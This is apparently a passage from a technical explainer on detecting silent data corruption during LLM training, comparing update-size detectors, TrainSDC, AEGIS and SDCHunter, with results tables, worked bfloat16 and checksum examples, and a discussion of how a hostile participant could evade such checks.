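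An operator who watches only the loss would notice spikes but miss a node like node 10, which kept producing wrong activations and gradients without causing a loss spike. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a shadow replica, a spare that repeats the work of a different replica at each step and compares gradients. With 100 replicas, the spare would add about 1% to the number of devices and check each replica once every 100 steps. It would take about 1,000 steps on average to catch a fault that affects one step in ten, and about a million to catch one that affects one step in 10,000.

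### A detector based on the size of the update

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults so that they knew when each one occurred. They trained Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU and flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications.

The models used bfloat16, which stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2ʲ). Flips that changed a number by a factor of 16 or less had no measurable effect on the final loss. Factors of 256 and 65,536 raised the loss, and larger factors produced NaN ("not a number"), a value that spreads through later calculations and can halt training.

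The team examined three warning signs:

- **The loss** sometimes rose briefly after a fault in the forward pass, but healthy training has small spikes too.
- **The gradient norm**, the overall size of the gradient, was normally about 2. Faults in the backward pass pushed it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. It can also jump in healthy training.
- **Attention logits** are the scores that determine how much weight each token gives to the others. A sudden jump in the largest score was strong evidence of corruption, but only faults in one of the forward calculations caused it.

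Faults in the backward pass did far more lasting harm because they directly affect the parameter update. Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard, limits this harm by multiplying any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit τ by τ/norm. But if the norm is infinite, this factor is zero and the whole gradient is lost, so one faulty chip could erase the work of thousands of devices for that step.

The detector therefore looks at how much the parameters are about to change. It calculates the typical size of the update for each group of parameters and takes the largest, Rₜ. It raises a flag when

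|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α·√ΔGₜ),

where μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, ΔGₜ is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. Altenbernd and colleagues chose α = 0.05. If the gradient norm rises by 1, the update size must then change by 20 times its usual amount to trigger a flag. If the norm rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. An infinite or NaN norm always triggers a flag.

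If the gradient norm stays the same or falls, ΔGₜ is zero and the threshold becomes infinite. The detector can't flag a fault in such a step, however much the update changes.

### Repeating the last step

When the detector raises a flag, the system reruns the training step from the same model and data. If the flag was a false alarm, the repeated update is the same and training continues. If a fault caused the flag, the rerun will probably give a different result, which the system uses instead.

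Altenbernd and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps. A fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The table gives the loss on held-out text:

| Parameters | No faults | Faults, no detector | Faults, steps repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, while repeating the work takes only one step. The detector slowed training by about 1%.

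At this setting, the detector raised no false alarms in fault-free training. If that covers all 21 fault-free runs, or 210,000 steps, the true false-alarm rate is probably below one in 70,000 steps. Missed faults are harder to judge because Altenbernd and colleagues plot the share of injected faults that the detector caught but don't state the figures. They argue that this share means little because many faults do no harm. The results in the table support this argument for the loss, but experiments by Ma and colleagues show that a model can change considerably while its loss stays the same.

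The test may also overstate how reliable it is to repeat a step, because the team switched off the faults during the repeat for simplicity. A real fault that lasts several steps could spoil the repeat as well, especially if the same chip runs it.

### Why the largest jump isn't always the worst

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from a fault as both the largest rise in the loss at any later time and the rise that remained at the end of training. In tests on two small language models, the faults that were worst by one measure differed from those that were worst by the other.

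In attention, the model calculates a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens to get the attention logits, which softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

A fault in an attention value can make the output enormous. The loss jumps, but later layers rescale the signal and later training steps largely undo the damage. A fault in a query or key changes only the attention weights. For example, if three tokens have logits of 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. If a fault changes the first logit to 1,000, that token gets all the weight. The model then attends to the wrong token, but the output is still of ordinary size. Xia and colleagues found that such faults barely changed the loss at first but left the largest change at the end.

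Any detector that looks for unusually large numbers would miss the query or key fault, which has a lasting effect, but flag the value fault, even though its effect fades.

TrainSDC calculates queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the signal grows across selected layers on each device and compares this growth with the median of the other replicas. Leaving the device out of its own reference avoids the problem that a plain three-sigma rule has in small groups. If either check fails, the system repeats the step before updating the model.

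In the backward pass, TrainSDC makes faults less harmful instead of detecting them. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are zero, and flipping a zero to a one makes the number larger. TrainSDC multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and divides them by 2¹⁵ before the update. For example, flipping exponent bit 4 of a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ makes it 65,536 times too large. After the multiplication, the gradient is 2⁻⁵ and the same bit is already a one, so the flip makes it 65,536 times too small. The model then loses one number's contribution, which does much less harm than a huge error. Flips in the highest exponent bit remain dangerous because that bit is zero in every number smaller than 2.

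### What TrainSDC catches and misses

The main tests used models with about 1.2 billion (Llama) and 0.6 billion (Qwen) parameters on six GPUs, with 813 faults in 814 training steps, vastly more than any real cluster has. Each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers. Xia and colleagues also ran the detector of Altenbernd and colleagues for comparison:

| Model and protection | Extra time per step | Rise in perplexity, 10 numbers | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 numbers |
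| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, none | 0% | 4.04 | training failed |
| Llama, update-size detector | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| Llama, TrainSDC | 1.65% | about 0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, none | 0% | 5.43 | training failed |
| Qwen, update-size detector | 11.2% | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, TrainSDC | 6.76% | about 0 | 0.18 |

The update-size detector did better against the larger faults, presumably because they triggered it more often. Its overhead in this test was over ten times what Altenbernd and colleagues measured, and Xia and colleagues don't explain why. The difference may come from their implementation or from running on six GPUs instead of one.

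In fault-free training, TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It missed many more faults than the perplexity figures suggest. Across tests with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 corrupted numbers, it flagged 71% of the forward-pass faults in the Llama model and 63% in the Qwen model. With only 10 corrupted numbers, those rates fell to 43% and 41%. It caught every fault in the queries and keys, but faults in the attention logits and weights calculated from them made up 29% of the misses.

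The recall figures exclude the backward pass, where about half of the faults occurred. With 10 corrupted numbers, gradient scaling alone cut the rise in perplexity to 0.07 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen, while either forward check alone left it above 3. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from gradient scaling, a part of TrainSDC that raises no flags. It allows the training run to continue but doesn't show the operator which GPU needs replacing.

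### Finding the faulty device

TrainSDC compares replicas mainly to save the training step, though the comparison also identifies a suspect. Xia and colleagues cite AEGIS, by Lei and colleagues, as work that identifies faulty GPUs during training. AEGIS first runs quick checks on each GPU, then verifies any suspicious result while the GPU waits for data from another pipeline stage.

One check is a simpler form of ZORRO's shortcut for matrix multiplication. To multiply A by B and add up each row of the result, a GPU can also add up the rows of B first and multiply A by those sums, which takes far less work. For example:

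| | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| A × B | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| Sums of the rows of A × B | 41 | 93 |
| A × sums of the rows of B | 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 | 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 |

If a faulty GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

Ma and colleagues tried such checksums on their faulty nodes but did not get reliable results. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those nodes' faults lay outside the matrix multiplication units. Another obstacle, according to Lei and colleagues, is that rounding to bfloat16 causes mismatches that can hide a real fault. AEGIS takes the sums inside the chip, before the chip rounds the result. In tests with injected errors, checksums taken after rounding reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

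The other check uses calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, GPUs often discard activations after the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. The two results should match exactly, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance.

AEGIS traced the 18 incidents to 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. Other checks found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, but any faults that no method detected are not counted. Running AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

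AEGIS also issues warnings when one replica's checksum differences are far larger than those of the others. Of the 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with confirmed faults and 6 from a GPU that looked highly suspicious but passed every offline test. Three more came early in training and were probably false alarms, and Lei and colleagues don't account for the last one. Precision was therefore at least 52%, or 81% if the suspicious GPU was faulty.

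SDCHunter, developed by Zheng and colleagues, instead runs after something has visibly gone wrong. It splits the replicas into two halves and has both repeat the same recent training steps on the same data. The software again fixes the order of operations, so healthy replicas match exactly. SDCHunter compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between pipeline stages to find the group of machines where the two halves first differ. The operator can remove that group and resume training within an hour, while further tests identify the exact GPU.

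SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. In tests with injected faults, it caught 91%, compared with 16% for monitoring the loss and 17% for monitoring the gradient norm. It added about 4% to training time. Repeating the original workload matters because some of the GPUs made an error only about once in 100 million attempts, and often only with particular calculations and input values.

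### An accident is easier to catch than an adversary

Most of these detectors would fail against a hostile participant. AEGIS runs its quick checks on the same GPU it is checking. A broken GPU still reports its mismatches, but an attacker who controls the device can send false activations with matching fingerprints. Another participant has to do the check to catch such an attacker, as in the duplicated pipelines of Lu and colleagues.

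A fault also doesn't adapt to the threshold. An attacker who knew Altenbernd and colleagues' rule could keep each update just small enough to pass, or make changes only when the gradient norm is falling. A faulty chip may do this once by chance, but it won't do so consistently.

SDCHunter needs at least one healthy replica and can separate several faulty ones as long as they don't all make the same mistake. That is a safe assumption for rare, independent faults, but attackers could coordinate their false results. TrainSDC flags a device for abnormal signal growth only if its score is at least 1.5 times the next highest, so two attackers could avoid this check by sending equally abnormal signals.

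### Repeating a step or removing a device

The response to a flag determines how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. At its strictest setting, TrainSDC's signal-growth check flagged 33 of 200 fault-free steps with the Llama model and caught all 48 test faults that corrupted 10 numbers. At the setting Xia and colleagues chose, it flagged none of the 200 fault-free steps but caught only 17 of the 48 faults.

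Under the strict setting, repeating a step after each flag adds about 17% to the computation, which an operator might accept during a critical part of training. Banning a device after each flag would remove a healthy one about every six steps. Sentinel bans devices rather than repeating steps, so it needs its violation counter.

Repeating flagged steps takes more compute as the number of devices grows, because one device's flag makes all of them repeat the step. If each of 10,000 healthy devices has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm at every step, at least one of them raises a flag in 63% of steps. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest testing the combined gradient once per step instead. This prevents false alarms from adding up across devices, but the combined gradient doesn't show which device was at fault.

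Repeating a step is also a poor defense against an attacker, who can behave correctly the second time and cheat again later. It doesn't fix a broken chip either. Every fault that AEGIS found recurred on the same GPU, sometimes after seconds and sometimes after days. Some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied failed on every attempt, so repeating a step on the same chip may produce another error.

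For hardware faults, an operator can use both responses, first repeating the step after a flag, then removing the device if an exact comparison confirms an error. Removing a device by mistake does less harm in a data centre than in a network of volunteers, because the operator still owns the chip and can test it. But passing a test doesn't prove that the chip is healthy. Lei and colleagues restarted one faulty GPU, which then passed all the offline tests, but the same fault returned a month later.
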